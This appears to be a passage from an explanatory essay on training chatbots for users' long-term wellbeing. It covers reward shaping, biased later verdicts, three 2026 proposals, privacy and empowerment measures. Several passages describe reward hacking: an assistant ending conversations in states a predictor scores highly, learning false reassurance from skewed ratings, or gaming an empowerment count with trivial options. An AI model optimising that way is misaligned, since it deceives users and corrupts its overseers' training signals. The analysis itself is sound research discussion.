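Comparing whole conversations comes closest to the real goal and avoids dividing credit among replies, but it produces the least data. A sensible developer would probably use a few of these comparisons to check the markers and train the predictor, then repeat the check after a chatbot has trained on the markers.

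A predictor can supply feedback after every reply without changing what the chatbot is ultimately trying to achieve, provided developers add its predictions in the right way. The method is potential-based shaping. Let *s* be the situation before a reply and *s*′ the situation after it. Let Φ (the potential) be a function that says how promising a situation looks, and let γ be the discount factor. The extra reward for the reply is

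*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding this bonus to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the setting, other kinds of bonus can change the best policy.

Take γ = 1, and let the final reward be 1 if our user says a month later that the conversation helped and 0 if she says it didn't. The predictor starts by giving a good verdict a 50% chance. The assistant asks what her sister would say about the house, and the chance rises to 70%, so this reply earns +0.2 at once. Its next reply calls the sister greedy. The chance falls to 40%, which costs 0.3. When our user gives her verdict, there is nothing left to predict and the potential returns to 0, so the last adjustment is −0.4. The adjustments add up to

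0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.5

This total is the negative of the starting potential. Any other sequence of replies would have produced the same total because the intermediate values cancel out. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the same idea in terms of cycles, where an agent gains nothing by returning to where it started. So an assistant couldn't collect points by upsetting our user and then calming her down.

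Shaping therefore helps with timing, because the assistant learns straight away that calling the sister greedy was probably a mistake. But if the original reward were minutes of conversation, the best policy would still be the one that kept the user talking longest, however well the potential was chosen. As Anderson and colleagues say, someone has to specify the long-term goal separately.

The guarantee also depends on the last step. Most users will ignore a question that arrives a month later. If the developers then leave the final prediction in place, the adjustments add up to the final potential minus the starting one. The assistant then earns more reward by ending conversations in whatever state the predictor scores highest, so the prediction becomes the goal and has all the faults of an ordinary reward model.

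### When the later verdict is wrong

Even if every user gave a verdict, some verdicts could be wrong, because people can misjudge an experience after they know its consequences. The simplest case is bad luck, as when our user follows good advice to ring her sister, calls at a bad moment and regrets it. Averaging over many people largely removes this kind of error.

Averages can still mislead when a rare outcome matters far more than a common one. Suppose one in twenty people with a certain kind of mole has cancer, and a chatbot tells all twenty to see a doctor. The nineteen healthy people feel they wasted a day and rate the advice 2 out of 5, while the one with cancer rates it 5. The average is 2.15. If the chatbot had told everyone not to worry, the healthy people might have rated it 4 and the sick one 1, for an average of 3.85. Training on these later ratings would teach the chatbot to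 reassure people. All twenty know what happened and answer honestly, but a five-point scale can't show how much more a life matters than a wasted day. A developer can give the rare case more weight, but then the developer decides how much it matters.

Rationalisation produces an error that may get worse with time. If our user cuts off her sister, admitting this was a mistake would be painful, and each year of silence gives her a stronger motive to believe it wasn't. Her later judgement also relies on memory, which may give too much weight to how things ended, and on preferences that the assistant may have helped change. Some people who act on false beliefs never regret it, as in the Claude conversations.

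Users can't notice other harms because they never see what would have happened otherwise. In the shopping study, the people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that had talked them out of an excellent purchase would have kept its good rating. Likewise, our user can't compare her winter with the one she would have had if the assistant had suggested ringing a friend.

Different checks can catch different errors. Randomly giving people different versions of an assistant shows each version's average effect, even if nobody can tell how it affected them personally. Researchers can also record facts that don't depend on a person's verdict, such as whether a user still speaks to her sister. But they then have to decide whether that is a good outcome, and it may not be if the sister is abusive. Asking people for their verdict at several times helps too, because if it changes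 between one week and one year, researchers should be wary of relying on either answer.

Later judgement is therefore better evidence than immediate approval when people learn facts they didn't have before, such as finding out that a television lacks a feature. Its advantage is much smaller when the main facts stay hidden or people have a strong motive to defend what they did.

### A mode, a research programme or many authorities?

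Three papers from 2026 argue that immediate approval is a poor target for systems that advise people on their lives, but they differ on how much should change and who should choose the new target.

Anderson and colleagues make the most limited proposal, which is that companies should offer at least one easily accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing, and let users decide whether to turn it on. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The ordinary mode could stay as it is, since Anderson and colleagues consider immediate preference a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

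Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, see danger in those ordinary tasks as well. They call the narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and examine its possible effects on thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. One study they cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. An opt-in mode for personal advice would not help a doctor who uses the assistant only at work. Their proposal is less concrete than Anderson's. They call for research methods that turn long-term evidence into training targets, and for developers to be explicit about whose welfare they are optimising and over what period.

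In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) go furthest, proposing that developers aim at human flourishing from the choice of training data onwards, while keeping systems safe. The team, which includes staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, rejects a single definition of flourishing. They argue that individuals should decide what the system helps them become, and that communities should be able to adapt models to their own values under many separate centres of oversight. They also distinguish guidance a person has authorised from goals somebody else sets for her.

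Under the first proposal, our user might switch on a coach before discussing the house. The second would also lead developers to ask whether an assistant that drafts all her messages is making her worse at writing to her sister. The third might offer her a model that her church or a patients' group had adapted, which could give different advice about what sisters owe each other.

### Paternalism, privacy and contested values

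The paternalism objection is that a company which trains a chatbot for people's long-term good will end up overriding what they want. Anderson and colleagues answer that people opt in to the mode, hear a brief reason for any disagreement, and can overrule the assistant or leave. These safeguards answer most of the objection to an assistant that argues back. If our user asked for a coach, it does not wrong her by saying that she has described only her own side of the quarrel.

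Stated reasons and the ability to overrule advice give a user weaker protection against influence she can't see. She can overrule a piece of advice, but not the choice of outcomes that shaped thousands of replies before she arrived. A stated reason helps only if it is the real one, and a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional, and they want someone to audit those defaults and labels. The people whom flattery harms most may also be the least likely to switch on a coaching mode. That is a reason to make the default mode more honest, but not to force coaching on everyone.

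Privacy is harder to reconcile with the proposal. To learn from an outcome, a developer has to connect what a person says in March with what the assistant told her in February, which requires keeping some record of an intimate conversation. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary, collect as little as possible and protect privacy. They add that companies already train on engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits the effects.

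This reply justifies small studies better than monitoring everyone. A panel of volunteers could share their conversations for a year, and developers could use the results to train a predictor that needs no follow-up from other users. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and the sister in our example never agreed to have her quarrel studied. Anderson and colleagues also want a wellbeing mode to monitor patterns such as lost sleep, growing distress and dependence on the assistant. Those signs could reveal serious harm, but a system can detect them only by monitoring people's lives more closely.

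The objection from contested values is that no neutral party can say what counts as a good outcome. Letting each person judge her own life later answers at most part of this objection, because the developer still chooses what to ask and when. For example, asking our user whether she feels calmer may favour avoiding her sister, while asking whether she acted well may favour ringing her.

Laukkonen and colleagues accept that every choice of values reflects a cultural standpoint and that some people will find the result harmful. Spreading the decision among many communities makes it less likely that one company's view prevails everywhere. But a community can be as overbearing as a company, so the right to leave matters at least as much as the number of authorities. If a church adapts a model to encourage family loyalty, a member who needs to get away from a violent brother must be able to stop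 using that model without losing access to help.

These replies show how developers can make the value judgements in training for long-term benefit visible and reversible, but not how to remove them. That is a reasonable standard, because training on approval already contains value judgements that few users have seen.

### Aiming at people's power to pursue their own goals

If people cannot agree on what is good for our user, an assistant might aim to leave her better able to pursue whatever she decides is good. This aim would not depend on her verdict, and it would still work if her goals changed.

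One formal version is called empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Roughly, it asks how much a person's choice of actions can influence the future state of the world. In the simplest case, where each action has a certain result, it is

empowerment = log₂(number of different states she can reach)

If our user could spend Saturday in eight different ways, her empowerment is 3 bits. If her friends stop calling and four of those ways disappear, it falls to 2 bits. An assistant with this goal would have a reason to preserve her friendships even if it didn't know whether she prefers friends or solitude.

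The formula counts options without weighing how much each one matters. Sixteen new playlists would raise the count more than a reconciliation with her sister, and an assistant could score well by giving her many trivial choices on an evening when she is too tired to make any. Deciding which options count brings back the question of what is good for her. Giving her more power can also hurt other people. An assistant that helped her get the whole house would increase her options but reduce her sister's.

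Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measures closer to ordinary life. One is whether an assistant helps a person finish a task while building the skills to do it alone later. Others are changes in her sense of autonomy, competence and connection to people. Flattery can increase her sense of competence without making her more capable, so what she can do unaided is a better test. After a few months, researchers could ask her to write a difficult message without the assistant and compare it with one she wrote at the start.

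Even this test doesn't suit every use, because people reasonably hand over jobs they don't want to learn. Empowerment is also no guide to comforting someone who has lost her father. Empowerment seems more useful as a limit on other goals, so that an assistant aiming for favourable later judgements isn't allowed to get them by making a person unable to manage without it.

### What developers say they optimise for

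A company can truthfully describe its goal in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels: the overall goals of the company or a team, the measures it uses to judge a team's work over six to twelve months, the results it uses to decide whether to launch a feature after a week or two, and the quantities in the ranking formula. Putting a survey in the formula changes only the last of these.

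Meta uses a survey model in ranking Reels, and says it wants to capture people's true interests instead of only short-term engagement. But it reports success in terms of engagement and retention, and says that more relevant videos encourage people to return to the app more often.

Another Meta team, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, designed a question for that purpose. *Retentive Relevance* asked viewers how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and found that they were better than clicks or other surveys at predicting whether people returned the next day. But someone who wishes she could stop scrolling might truthfully answer "very likely". Denton and colleagues describe a general pattern in which recommender companies moved from clicks to "long-term value" and then mostly measured it by whether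 people stayed.

Developers of chatbots describe broader aims. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to consider users' wellbeing and long-term interests. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart for ChatGPT, gained instructions in December 2025 to love humanity, be curious and be warm. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the document that respondents disagreed with. The company made the final decision, and it rejected some of their proposals, including custom political content, because of the risks.

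Such documents describe how a model should behave, but not how much weight each reward had in training or which results led the company to release it. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose, for every mode, whether they optimise it for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. The disclosure would need to cover launch decisions too. A company that trained its assistant on users' judgements a month later, but chose between versions by counting return visits over two weeks, would still be selecting for return visits.
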